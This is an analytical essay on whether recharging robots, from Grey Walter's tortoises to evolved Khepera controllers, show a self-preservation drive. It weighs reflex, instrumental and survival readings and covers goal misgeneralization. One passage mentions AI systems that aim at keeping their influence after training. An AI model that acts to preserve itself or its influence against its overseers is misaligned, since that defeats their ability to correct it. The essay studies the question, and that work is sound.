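# Whether Robot Recharging Behavior Amounts to a Self-Preservation Drive

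## What recharging robots do and how their behavior can be read

A recharging robot is a mobile robot that returns to a power source when its battery runs low. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built the best-known early examples, a pair of wheeled "tortoises", around 1950, and robot vacuum cleaners now do much the same. Researchers have since also produced the behavior through artificial evolution, which copies and varies the control programs of the better-performing robots over many generations, and through training, which changes a single robot's program as the robot gains experience.

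Some of these researchers describe the result in biological terms. Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist in Japan, built the Cyber Rodents, small wheeled robots that capture battery packs, to study agents under "the constraints of self-preservation and self-reproduction". Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, describe robots learning "basic survival behaviors". Doya went further in conversation. When a reporter for MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) watched several Cyber Rodents forage while another sat still, Doya remarked, "That one is lazy." Whether any such robot has a self-preservation drive depends on what the robots do and on what people mean by that term.

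### The common setup

Many of the experiments follow a design from Floreano and Mondada's *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), which used a wheeled robot called the Khepera. The robot drives around a walled arena with a simulated battery, a number that starts full and falls with every step. The trial ends when it reaches zero. The charger is often just a painted patch of floor, marked by a cue such as a lamp, and driving onto it refills the battery. The robot earns points for something other than charging, typically moving fast without hitting walls, and stops earning them when the battery is empty.

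Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery to save time. The Khepera's real battery lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, and they estimated that using it would have stretched a ten-day experiment to about six years. Their robot drew its actual power through a cable. When a robot "dies" in this kind of experiment, a counter has reached zero and the next robot's trial begins.

The score has a simple form. If *s*ₜ is the number of points earned at step *t*, *L* the step at which the trial ends, and *T* the longest trial allowed, then the total is

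*F* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_L) / *T*.

Recharging isn't a term in this formula and matters only because it makes *L* larger. In the Khepera version, a full battery lasted 50 steps and a trial could last 150, so a robot that never found the charger could score at most a third of the theoretical maximum. A robot had to recharge at least twice to keep moving to the end, and it earned no points for steps spent parked on the charger.

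Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003), in *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, made recharging gradual, so that a full charge took 100 steps on the patch and lasted 285 steps away from it, and they put the charger in a new place for each trial. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) makes a bigger change. It rewards the robot for keeping its battery near a set level, whereas the Khepera design did not reward recharging directly.

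### Evolving a controller and training one

A robot's controller is the circuit, neural network or program that turns its sensor readings into movement. In most of this work, the controller is a small neural network that outputs wheel speeds, and the strengths of its connections determine how the robot behaves.

Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe how evolution sets those strengths. The experimenter starts with perhaps a hundred controllers with random connections and lets each one drive a robot for a while. A fitness function scores each controller's performance. The computer copies the high scorers, mixes the connection values of pairs of them, makes a few random changes and runs the new generation. A few hundred rounds are often enough to turn aimless spinning into competent driving.

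Training changes one controller during its lifetime. A reward function supplies a signal as the robot acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller's connections so that actions that led to reward become more likely. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) explains that evolution gets a single value for how well an individual did over its whole life, while a learning individual continually gets feedback through its sensors.

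This difference affects claims about a robot's goals. In the plain evolutionary setup, the network's connections stay fixed while the robot drives, and the network does not receive the fitness score as an input. The computer uses the score only between generations, to decide what to copy. An evolved robot can therefore behave in a way that raises its score without anything inside it representing the score.

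Fitness and reward can be the same quantity. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* uses one measure of success at reaching target points as both. They can also diverge, as they do in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024). Its simulated agents lose energy at every step, and lose more when they move. Agents with more energy are less likely to die and more likely to have offspring. Each agent inherits a reward function with one weight on eating and one on moving, and learns during its life to collect as much of that reward as it can. A positive reward for eating evolved, as one would expect. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases and strongly positive in others. Agents with a strongly positive movement reward learn to move partly for that reward, even though moving uses energy they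 need to survive and reproduce.

The Cyber Rodents had a milder version of the same gap. Doya and Taniguchi (2019) recount in *Toward Evolutionary and Developmental Intelligence* that a robot's chance of passing on its genes rose with its battery level, but the robots evolved a reward for seeing a battery pack.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says "the robot wants to survive" may mean that its designer intended it to keep running, or that the selection or reward process that produced its controller favored robots that kept running. They may also mean that the controller registers the battery's state, so that this state actually changes what the wheels do, or that the robot would still act to keep itself running if conditions were different. These are separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

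In a hypothetical example, an engineer wants a sweeping robot that will run unattended in a warehouse for months. She evolves its controller in a room two meters wide, with a charger in one corner and a lamp above the charger. A full battery lasts 200 steps, a trial lasts at most 600, and the fitness function counts the floor tiles swept. After 300 generations, the best sweeper drives around the room in wide loops, crosses the charger about every 150 steps and never runs out of power.

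The engineer intended the robot to keep itself running. Selection rewarded sweeping tiles, and rewarded running time only because a stopped robot sweeps nothing. The controller receives a battery reading, but when the engineer inspects the network, she finds the connections from that input so weak that "full" and "empty" produce the same wheel speeds. The robot steers by the lamp, and its loops happen to be short enough to reach the charger before the battery runs out. When she moves it to the warehouse, with the lamp and charger in one corner, a loop takes 400 steps and the robot stops halfway round. Back in the small room, she moves only the lamp to the opposite corner, and the robot circles past the lamp until the battery is empty.

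The description "it wants to survive" was true of the engineer's plans and roughly true of what selection favored, but false of the controller and of what the robot did once the room changed.

Suppose a second run of the same evolution produces a sweeper that does use its battery input, turning toward the lamp when its charge falls below a quarter. It earns the same score as the first sweeper. With half the battery capacity, it returns to the lamp after fewer steps, while the first sweeper runs flat. If the lamp is moved, both run flat. Responding to the battery level is a real difference between the two, but it falls well short of a general tendency to stay in operation.

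In real experiments, a quantity's name can also suggest a role it doesn't have. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of small robots to find a feeding zone, with a "hunger" value among the inputs to each network. Hunger rises at every step away from food, but fitness counts only the time spent over the food, and every episode lasts its full 60 seconds however hungry the robots get, so none of them can starve. A robot built by Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots*, comes closer to what "hunger" suggests. It learns to associate the color of a lamp with the lamp's effect on its internal state, such as charging the battery, and can seek out that color again when its charge is low. This doesn't show whether it would look for some other way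 to stay powered.

### Three readings of the behavior

Recharging can be read as a reflex, a fixed response to local cues that happens to keep the robot charged in its training arena. The first sweeper's recharging is purely a reflex in this sense.

On the instrumental reading, recharging is a means to whatever earns the robot its score or whatever the robot pursues. The robot should keep recharging only as long as doing so serves that end.

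On the survival reading, the robot has at least a rudimentary goal of continuing to exist or operate. Recharging is then one means to that goal, and the robot should use others when they are needed.

The last two readings depend on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. People mostly want money as a means, for example, but want to be free of pain for its own sake. The same outcome can be either kind of goal. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay about AI systems, contrasts a system that aims "terminally" at keeping its influence after training with one that aims at it "instrumentally", because influence would help with some other long-term goal. The two systems can behave identically throughout training.

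In a loose sense, the instrumental reading is true of nearly every evolved robot that recharges, since selection kept the behavior because it raised the score. Floreano and Mondada seem to mean more when they call the timely return to the charger one of several "sub-goals created by the agent itself". That claim is about the robot itself, so it needs evidence about the controller, which the history of selection can't supply.

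### Why the training arena cannot decide

All three readings predict that a robot with a low battery will drive to the charger in the arena where it evolved, so watching more trials of the same kind doesn't help us choose between them.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this problem precisely in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their example is a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. The designer's goal is "go to the cheese", and "go to the corner" is a proxy for it. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every behavior that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In such a maze, training never penalizes the mouse for heading to the corner. A room where the lamp always stands over the charger is also non-distinguishing, with "go to the lamp" as the proxy for "go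 to the charger".

A few exceptions in training may not fix this. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training accepts any behavior whose average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. A theorem proved by Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that a robot that always follows the lamp can pass if the lamp and the charger are in different places in no more than 2 percent of the training rooms. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches the related result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may leave an agent competently pursuing the wrong one elsewhere.

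The dispute between the readings therefore turns on interventions, changes that an experimenter makes to the robot or its surroundings after training.

| Change | Reflex reading | Instrumental reading | Survival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp moves away from the charger | Goes to the lamp and runs flat | Looks for the charger, if running still earns points | Looks for the charger |
| Recharging costs more points than it earns | Recharges as before | Stops recharging | Recharges anyway |
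| A new hazard, unlike anything in training, can switch the robot off | No response to the danger | Avoids it as far as that protects the score | Avoids it even at the expense of the score |

Researchers need to test more than one kind of change to determine whether a robot's recharging is a reflex, an instrumental goal or a survival goal. Moving the lamp doesn't distinguish the two kinds of goal, and a reflex can't be distinguished from a survival goal just by making the robot give up more to recharge.

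Changes of this sort do reveal differences between robots that looked equally good before. In the experiment by Godzik and colleagues, some controllers explored until their energy was dangerously low, then headed for the light and stayed until they were fully charged. Others mostly loitered near the charger and wandered in at random. The explorers look much more like animals managing their energy reserves, but in an arena three times larger the loiterers lost less of their score, because the explorers failed to turn back in time. When recharging became twice as slow, the best explorers came out ahead because they stayed on the charger until the battery was full, so either test alone would have given a misleading ranking.

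Failure under changed conditions is also hard to interpret, because a robot may have the goal but lack the means to reach it. When Godzik and colleagues added obstacles to the arena, no controller could reach the charger if an obstacle was in the way. We can learn a good deal from this about how the controllers steered, but very little about their goals. Similarly, a robot whose only long-range sensor detects light would fail the lamp test whatever its goals were. A fair test must leave the robot a way to succeed that its sensors can detect.

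Running many tests also helps. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of simulated agents from more than 100 training procedures, with agents from each procedure tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Godzik and colleagues tested their robots in three: one with obstacles, one with more room and one with a slower charger.

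## The Khepera experiment, in which recharging evolved without being rewarded

Floreano and Mondada came to recharging through a problem with fitness functions. They had been evolving Kheperas to drive around a maze without hitting its walls, and their first attempt at a score was

Φ = *V*(1 − *i*).

Here *V* is the average speed of the two wheels and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot scores well under this formula by running its wheels fast and staying away from walls. Mondada and Floreano, in *Evolution of neural control structures*, report that the robots evolved to drive in circles slightly smaller than the widest open space in the maze, which scored very well but was useless for getting around. After trying several versions, they fixed the problem by adding a term that penalized turning.

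For the next experiment, they removed the penalty and changed the robot and its surroundings instead, adding a simulated battery, a charger and a lamp. They wanted to see whether complex behavior would evolve without being specified in the score.

### The robot, the arena and the network

The Khepera is a disc 55 mm across that weighs 70 grams. Its arena measured 40 by 45 cm. A tower 25 cm high stood in one corner, and its 15 small lamps were the only light in the room. The charger was a black area of floor beneath the tower that extended about 8 cm from the corner and covered roughly 3 percent of the arena floor.

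The 50-step battery lasted about 20 seconds and drained at the same rate whatever the wheels were doing. The experimenters capped trials at 150 steps because a robot that stayed on the charger would otherwise have run indefinitely.

The controller was a neural network with 12 inputs: eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor under the robot that distinguished black floor from gray, and the battery level. These fed five hidden units between the inputs and outputs. Each hidden unit also received the activity of all five from the previous step, and these recurrent connections gave the network a short memory. Two output units set the speed and direction of the wheels. The network had 60 connections from inputs to hidden units, 25 recurrent connections, 10 connections from hidden units to outputs, and a threshold for each of the seven hidden and output units, for a total of 102 numbers.

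Each generation had 100 controllers. A workstation tested them one at a time on the same physical robot, driving it at random for five seconds between trials so that no controller started where the last one had stopped. When a controller was copied, each of its numbers had a one-in-five chance of changing at random. The robot ran in a dark room for ten days and 240 generations, about 24,000 trials, and the experimenters went in only to replace burnt-out bulbs.

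### Why recharging spread

Steps on the charger earned no points, and the robot would have scored almost none there even without that rule, because the walls on two sides kept *i* high. The robot therefore gave up a few steps' worth of points on each visit and gained only from the extra steps that the new charge allowed.

Floreano and Mondada estimated from the robot's feasible speed and the arena's layout that the best achievable total was about 0.7. We can estimate the payoff by assuming, generously, that every step away from the charger earns 0.7 and that crossing the patch takes about three steps. The total is the sum of these points divided by 150.

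| What the robot does | Steps it lasts | Steps that score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never finds the charger | 50 | 50 | 0.23 |
| Crosses the charger once by luck, at step 30 | 80 | 77 | 0.36 |
| Returns whenever about five steps of charge remain | 150 | about 140 | 0.65 |
| Finds the charger at step 30 and parks on it | 150 | 30 | 0.14 |

Although recharging earned no points itself, the setup rewarded it heavily. A robot that crosses the charging patch once by chance scores about 50% more than one that never does, so selection could start to favor recharging before any controller was able to steer toward the patch. Returning regularly nearly triples the score.

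The parked robot lasts as long as any of the others but gets the lowest score in the table. Selection in this arena favored fast movement away from walls, and favored survival only when it allowed more of that movement.

The formula also slightly favors returning late. A robot that returns with five steps of charge left needs three visits to last the trial, at around steps 45, 90 and 135. One that returns every 25 steps needs at least four, and each extra visit lowers its score by about 0.014. Missing the first return lowers the score by more than 0.4. Returning late therefore risks a large loss for a small gain unless the robot's timing is very good.

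According to Mondada and Floreano, the lifespans of the best robots reached the 150-step limit after about 150 generations. Over the last 90 generations, these robots also spent less and less time on the charger, and scores were still rising when the experiment ended. Since the best robots could hardly live any longer by then, most of the remaining gains had to come from driving faster, keeping clear of the walls and making shorter stops.

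The same formula had produced circling in the maze. Circling was possible here too, and Floreano and Mondada point out that a robot could do reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the arena. The battery limits such a robot to 0.23, which is presumably why robots that circled lost out. But the battery may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because the maze robots also had a different enclosure, fewer sensors and no hidden units. Isolating the battery's effect would require a run in the same arena with a battery that never ran down, and the experimenters don't report one.

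### What the best robot did

After the last generation, Floreano and Mondada tested the best controller much as a biologist would test an animal. They fitted the Khepera with a laser positioning device and recorded its path, its battery level and the activity of every unit in its network.

The robot started on the charger, left quickly, and returned only when its battery was at about a tenth of its full charge, some five steps from empty. It stayed just long enough to turn around, then left again, repeating this cycle with very regular timing. Later accounts agree that the robot returned very late but disagree about how much charge remained. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, give a margin of two or three steps. Floreano, in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, gives about 2 percent of a full charge,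 which would be a single step. Floreano and Keller give 10 percent.

The most informative test used four starting points, all equally far from the charger. The experimenters started the robot from each point twice, once with a full battery and once with at most six steps of charge left. It avoided the charger every time its battery was full and drove straight there when its battery was low. The robot's starting position and the lighting were the same both times, so the battery reading must have caused the difference. The hypothetical sweeper whose battery input was too weak to affect its wheels would have taken the same path both times.

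Another test showed how the robot found its way to the charger. Normally it drove in long, nearly straight lines, turned sharply at the walls and usually made three or four such turns before heading for the charger. With the light tower off, it began much the same way, though its paths were more curved. Then it drove in circles in the middle of the arena for its last 18 steps. Eighteen steps is a little over a third of a full battery, and Floreano and Mondada concluded that the robot normally starts steering for the charger at roughly this level. Mondada and Floreano add that the exact level depended on the robot's position.

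Floreano and Mondada think the robot was probably circling to find the light. They may be right, but a simpler controller could produce the same path. If a low battery and darkness on both light sensors make one wheel run faster than the other, the robot will circle and appear to be searching. One dark run isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Experimenters could, for instance, switch the lamp back on at different points in the circle and see how the robot responds.

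The robot also failed to reach the charger from some starting positions and headings, usually missing by a few millimeters and at most by 3 cm. Floreano and Mondada suggest that evolution was incomplete, since the scores were still rising. They also found that the robot could reach the charger from the same positions if it was already moving when it passed through them. After it first found the charger, it kept returning reliably.

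All of these tests used one controller from one evolutionary run. The experimenters repeated the evolution from different random starting values and reached comparable scores in 150 generations, so the recharging wasn't a fluke. It is less certain that the best controllers from the other runs worked the same way internally.

### A hidden unit that seemed to track battery and place

One of the five hidden units, which Floreano and Mondada labeled h4, stood out in the recordings. While the robot wandered, the unit's activity stayed low and steady except for a couple of steps after each turn. When the battery reached a critical level, the activity rose until the robot reached the charger. Floreano and Mondada say the same rise occurred during the run in the dark. The robot was circling in the middle of the arena during that run, so the rise can't simply reflect the light getting brighter as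 the robot approaches the lamp.

They then checked whether the unit also responded to the robot's location. They held the recurrent signals at their average values, placed the robot at regularly spaced points around the arena, and recorded each hidden unit once at each point. They did this with the battery full and nearly empty, and with the robot facing toward and away from the lamp.

The readings of h4, plotted over the floor, formed a kind of map. They changed in an orderly way with distance from the charger when the robot faced away from the lamp. When it faced the lamp, the pattern was quite different and included something like a gateway where the robot usually entered the charging area. Floreano and Mondada compare this with the place cells of the rat hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, but they say the similarity is only functional.

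There is reason to be cautious about whether this one unit combined battery and place. Its maps looked nearly the same whether the battery was full or empty. Floreano and Mondada explain that the unit's response to the battery appears only while the robot drives freely, and its map only in the frozen snapshots. But in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers* they write of the same map that the battery level is "integrated elsewhere in the neural network". These accounts are hard to reconcile, unless h4 merely receives the result of a calculation that other units perform. The experimenters tried to combine the two kinds of measurement by disconnecting the wheels and recording for a few seconds at each location, but all the units fell into cycles unrelated to battery or place.

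The map also doesn't show, by itself, that the network stored any knowledge of the arena beyond a response to light and walls. With the recurrent signals held constant, a hidden unit's activity depends only on the current sensor readings. In a room with a single lamp in one corner, brightness varies in an orderly way across the floor, so almost any unit with a strong connection to the light sensors would show an orderly pattern too. Three of the other four hidden units did show one, though it was less precise. The robot could still have used the pattern to steer.

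A better test of what unit h4 did would have been to silence it alone and check whether the robot still returned to recharge. Floreano and Mondada report only a cruder test, in which they cut all the recurrent connections and the robot could no longer navigate properly.

### Whose sub-goals?

Floreano and Mondada say that the robot itself created the sub-goals of finding the charger and returning to it in time, in order to maximize its fitness function. There is a real case for talking about goals here, because the robot reached the charger from many starting points and by different paths when its battery was low, and left once the battery was full. Nobody programmed this behavior, and the fitness function did not explicitly reward it.

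But the experimenters supplied nearly everything that made recharging worth evolving. They gave the network a battery reading and a floor sensor, put the only lamp in the room directly over the charger, and chose a battery that lasted a third of the trial. More importantly, selection maximized the score from outside the robot. *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers* says that the controller "autonomously discovered" the charger and learned to return to it, but no controller had access to its score. If anything discovered that recharging raised the score, it was selection, over thousands of trials in which most controllers did worse.

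Floreano describes the robot's abilities as sub-goals that serve "the final goal described in the fitness function". That final goal was a formula on a workstation, and the robot could serve it without pursuing it. Mondada and Floreano say something similar about their maze robot. It had no needs of its own, so the fitness function was an artificial way of giving it the drives that animals have inside them. The later robot had something more like a need because of its battery, and it did respond to the battery, but the score was still on the workstation.

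The sub-goal explanation is right about why recharging evolved, but the tests don't show that the robot was pursuing recharging as a sub-goal. None of them made recharging lower the score to see whether the robot would give it up.

Floreano and Mondada also argue that stimulus and reaction alone can't explain the behavior, because the robot's reaction to a stimulus also depends on an internal representation of the arena. They compare this conclusion to the psychologist Edward Tolman's proposal in the 1940s that rats learn "cognitive maps" of mazes.

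The failed starts suggest that the controller was more than a table that pairs each set of current readings with a pair of wheel speeds. The robot missed the charger when it started at rest from certain positions, but could reach it from the same positions when it was already moving. Its sensors should have given much the same readings either way, so the difference probably came from the network's memory of the preceding steps. The test with full and low batteries is striking but weaker evidence. Battery level is one of the network's 12 inputs, so a fixed rule could turn the robot away from the light when that input is high and toward it when it's low.

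Floreano and Mondada are probably right to reject the simplest stimulus-reaction account, but the robot's recharging could still have been a reflex with a short memory. A fixed response to local cues can depend on what happened a second ago, and adding memory to it does not by itself add a goal.

In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, Floreano and Urzelai nevertheless cite the robot as evidence that evolution can produce more than reactive intelligence. In the same passage, they describe robots that other researchers evolved to find a hidden location. Those robots performed about as well as rats trained under the same conditions, using simple sequences of movements that exploited the geometry of the enclosure. A robot's success at finding a place is therefore weak evidence that it has a map of that place.

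### Selecting for length of life alone

Floreano and Mondada thought of their fitness function as a general survival criterion, but conceded that it still included a vague measure of performance. They suggested an experiment that would remove that measure by dropping the fitness function and "simply reproducing those individuals that live longer".

In their arena, a score based on lifespan would probably produce a robot that parks on the charger. A robot that drives onto the black patch and stops there lasts the full 150 steps, as long as one that makes three perfectly timed trips. It also has to find the charger only once, so parking would probably evolve sooner. Parking would be one of the best strategies under this score, although it was the worst in the table above under the 1996 score. The elaborate part of the Khepera's behavior, with its long tours and late returns, seems to result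 more from the points for movement than from the threat of an empty battery.

No one appears to have rerun the Khepera experiment this way, but several projects come close. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a simulated group of robots that shared one charging station, with a fitness score that rose when robots survived longer. In 10 of 30 evolutionary runs, the scores never got much above those of the random controllers at the start. Some of these runs had converged on robots that moved slowly in small circles. Driving slowly saved energy and prolonged their lives a little, but it made them less likely to find the charger, which would have kept them alive much longer. In other runs one robot survived at the expense of the rest. The Khepera couldn't have gained anything by slowing down, because its battery drained at the same rate at any speed.

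Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, rely on the fitness function implicit in the environment instead of one written by an experimenter. In their method, mEDEA, a robot passes on its controller by meeting other robots. *An investigation of environmental influence on the benefits of adaptation mechanisms* describes a two-phase test of the method. In one phase, movement uses no energy, and a robot needs to meet only one other to leave a copy of its controller. In the other, it has to harvest energy before it can move and meet anyone. Energy matters in mEDEA because it leads to meetings. A robot that kept itself running forever in an empty corner would leave no copies, so selection favors robots that spread their controllers, and survival helps them do that.

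Training offers a more direct route. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) takes the probability of surviving many steps as the quantity that an agent should maximize, and criticizes most earlier work on survival for using hand-made rewards that don't guarantee survival behavior. The basic mathematics is simple. If *p*ₜ is the chance of surviving step *t*, given that the agent has survived so far, then the chance of surviving *T* steps is

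*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T,

and the logarithm of this product is the sum log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_T. Standard learning algorithms already maximize a sum of rewards over time. The full derivation also has to allow for the many paths that an agent might take, and it arrives at a lower bound with the same form as the usual training objective, given a particular choice of reward function. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore train an agent for survival and nothing else. In the Khepera's arena, such an agent could do no better than to drive to the charger and stay there.

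## Recharging as a reflex fitted to one arena

The simplest explanation of recharging is that a robot responds to lamps or walls in a fixed way, and those responses happen to take it to the charger. This explanation best fits Walter's tortoises and some of the robots that evolved in a simulated version of the Khepera experiment. Other robots that evolved in the same simulation recharged just as well by other means.

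### What counts as a reflex

A reflex is a fixed response to a robot's immediate surroundings. If *x* stands for what its sensors register about those surroundings, such as light, nearby walls and the color of the floor, and *u* for the speeds of its wheels, then a reflex is a rule of the form

*u* = *f*(*x*).

The same readings always produce the same movement. *x* can include readings from the last second or so, since a robot may need that long to finish a turn.

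Other responses also depend on an internal state. They have the form

*u* = *f*(*x*, *s*),

where *s* is a signal inside the controller about something other than the immediate surroundings. The state acts as a gate, because it determines which response the surroundings produce. Experimenters can look for a gate by keeping the surroundings the same and changing only the state.

A battery reading has to count as part of *s*, even though it reaches the controller through an input, as the light readings do. If it counted as part of *x*, every network without a memory would be a reflex by definition.

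A gate can be unrelated to the robot's needs. *Boolean network robotics* (2011) describes a small wheeled robot, the e-puck, whose task is to drive toward a light until there is a sharp sound, such as a hand clap, and away from the light from then on. The clap is brief, so the controller has to store a record of it. Afterward, the same light readings produce the opposite movement. This is a clear case of gating, but neither movement helps supply the robot with power.

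### The reflex reading in four claims

Applied to a particular robot, the reflex reading comes to this:

1. The controller turns the same surroundings into the same movements, however full the battery is.
2. In the arena where the controller evolved, or for which someone designed it, those movements bring the robot to the charger before the battery runs out.
3. Evolution or the designer kept the controller because of this result, and nothing in the arena called for a more flexible one.
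4. If the arena changes so that the movements no longer lead to the charger, the robot will go on making them until it runs flat.

Claim 2 is true of any robot that recharges successfully, so it can't help us decide. Experimenters can test claim 1 by changing the battery level and claim 4 by changing the arena. It is worth keeping these two claims separate because a robot can fail the test of claim 1 and still behave as claim 4 predicts.

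Fixed responses could keep a robot charged for a long time. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes simulated robots that evolved to approach a light, one of which stayed close to it for periods orders of magnitude longer than the trials in which it had evolved. It used a very simple routine, reversing past the light, driving forward when its right sensor brightened, and reversing again once that sensor had dimmed. From some starting positions, the left sensor played no part in the approach. If the floor around the light were a charger, this robot would stay charged indefinitely without reading its battery.

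### How the tortoises worked

Walter showed his first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949. He published little about their workings, and the published circuit diagram is hard to follow. Owen Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) reconstructs how they worked from notes, diagrams and photographs in the archives of the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, where Walter spent most of his career.

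A tortoise had three wheels. The front wheel drove and steered, and a photoelectric cell turned with it, so the cell always faced the direction of travel. The signal from the cell passed through two vacuum tubes, one after the other. Each tube amplified the signal and controlled a relay, which is an electrically operated switch. Each relay sent current to the steering motor when off and to the driving motor when on. Relay 1 could deliver only about half as much current as relay 2, because its supply ran through the headlamp and a resistor.

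These few parts give the tortoise three responses to light. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) traces the circuit in each case.

| Light reaching the cell | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | What the tortoise does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or none | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Wanders in loops |
| Moderate | On | On | Full speed | Stopped | Heads for the light |
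| Bright | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |

A moderate light has too little effect on the first tube to switch relay 1, but the signal is strong enough to switch relay 2 after both tubes have amplified it. A bright light switches relay 1 as well. So a tortoise approached a lamp from across the room and turned aside when it got close.

The shell hung loosely on a rubber mount, and a collision pushed it against a contact that fed the output of the second tube back into the first. The two relays then switched back and forth about once a second, and the tortoise butted and turned until it was free. Meanwhile, the circuit did not respond to light.

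Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger inside a hutch. A tortoise with a fresh battery was supposed to approach the hutch and then veer away from the bright lamp. As the battery ran down, so did the amplifiers' gain, the factor by which they multiply a signal. Eventually the hutch lamp would fail to switch relay 1 even at close range, so the tortoise would drive in. The charger would hold it until the battery was full. With its gain restored, the tortoise would veer away from the lamp again and leave.

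A little algebra makes the mechanism clearer. The brightness of a lamp falls with the square of the distance, as Walter's notes point out. Suppose, as a simplification, that relay 1 switches when the gain *g* times the brightness reaches a fixed level *k*. For a lamp of power *P*, the tortoise turns away at a distance

*d* = √(*gP*/*k*).

If a fully charged tortoise turns away 2 feet from the lamp, one with a quarter of the gain turns away at 1 foot. A tortoise reaches the charger once *d* is shorter than the distance from the charger to the lamp. In this formula, *g* and *P* appear only as a product, so a weak battery has the same effect as a dim lamp. Walter could have brought a fully charged tortoise into the hutch by fitting a weaker bulb.

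Nothing in the steering circuit measured the battery. A low battery just made the tortoise less sensitive to light. The charging system released the tortoise when its battery was full, but did not guide it back to the hutch. A low battery also didn't make recharging more urgent than anything else, since a tortoise caught on a chair leg would not respond to the hutch lamp, whether its battery was full or nearly flat.

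The tortoises also drove toward lights that could not charge them. Several archive photographs show Elsie approaching a candle and circling it. A text from the same archive, probably by Walter, describes a tortoise that goes back and forth between two candles until another stimulus appears or it "perishes for want of nourishment".

Walter thought of the machines in terms of reflexes. In his notes, he described how a tortoise that pushes light objects aside on its way to a lamp can end up arranging them neatly along a wall. He explained this tidiness as an "interaction of elementary reflex functions".

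### Whether the tortoises ever recharged

The scheme may never have worked, as Holland found no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle. Two time-exposure photographs show Elsie's path into the lit hutch, but they don't show its battery level. Viewers of a BBC newsreel from around 1950 heard that Elsie ran home when its batteries began to fail, and saw it head straight for the hutch. Holland concluded from the film that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering to make Elsie run so straight.

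Walter admitted that if the robots were left to themselves, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside", either while searching for a light or while stuck against obstacles and each other. The lamp later set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger.

The photographs may not show a lamp repelling a tortoise. One shows Elsie circling a lamp at a distance, which the archive text describes as a search for the best level of light. Holland points out that a tortoise could trace the same path without being repelled, by losing sight of the lamp and looping around until it faced the lamp again. This matters because the recharging scheme depends on the lamp keeping fully charged tortoises out.

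According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises*, the battery effect has not appeared in a restored tortoise from 1951 or in replicas, though finer relay adjustment and the right background light might produce it. The restored tortoise is weak evidence by itself, since the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* describes it as too fragile for extended experiments. It is also somewhat unclear what the effect was supposed to be. In a 1951 magazine article, K. H. Fletcher suggested that a tortoise with a weak battery failed to turn away from the lamp because the battery could not run the steering motor. On either account, the tortoise would enter the hutch because a low battery had disabled its means of avoiding the light.

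Many retellings leave out the doubts. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* says the tortoises danced near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in.

The reflex reading fits the tortoises well. But if the scheme had worked, a tortoise would have passed Floreano and Mondada's Khepera test by avoiding the lamp on a full battery and approaching it on a low one. That would violate claim 1 as worded, even though the circuit had no battery signal to gate the behavior. The test therefore shows that the battery affects the behavior, but not that the controller registers the battery's state. We know the Khepera's controller did, because its network had a battery input and the simulated battery powered nothing. With a tortoise, we would have to inspect the circuit or try a dimmer lamp to find out.

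### The same score from two kinds of controller

In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* (1998), Anil Seth repeated the Khepera experiment in simulation. He used the same kind of network, the same inputs and the same fitness function, but varied the noise, meaning random variation in the simulated world.

In the noisy condition, the sensor readings fluctuated and the robot's position and heading drifted. A robot that hit a wall ended up nearby, facing a random direction. The sizes of the arena and charger changed between trials. In the other condition, there was very little variation during a trial and none between trials, so the arena was exactly the same every time.

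Robots from the two conditions scored equally well. Seth then took six evolved robots from each condition and tested them in the normal arena, with the light off, and with the black patch removed so they could not recharge. He also tested one robot of each kind without walls, with the charger extended into a full circle around the light.

| Test | Robots evolved with noise | Robots evolved without noise |
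|---|---|---|
| Normal arena | Return to the charger repeatedly | Return to the charger repeatedly |
| Light off | Drive fairly straight at first, then circle | Drive much as before |
| Black patch removed | Go to where the charger was and stay nearby | Drive much as before |
| Walls removed | Reaches the charger far more often than the other robot | Reaches the charger only once in many tries |

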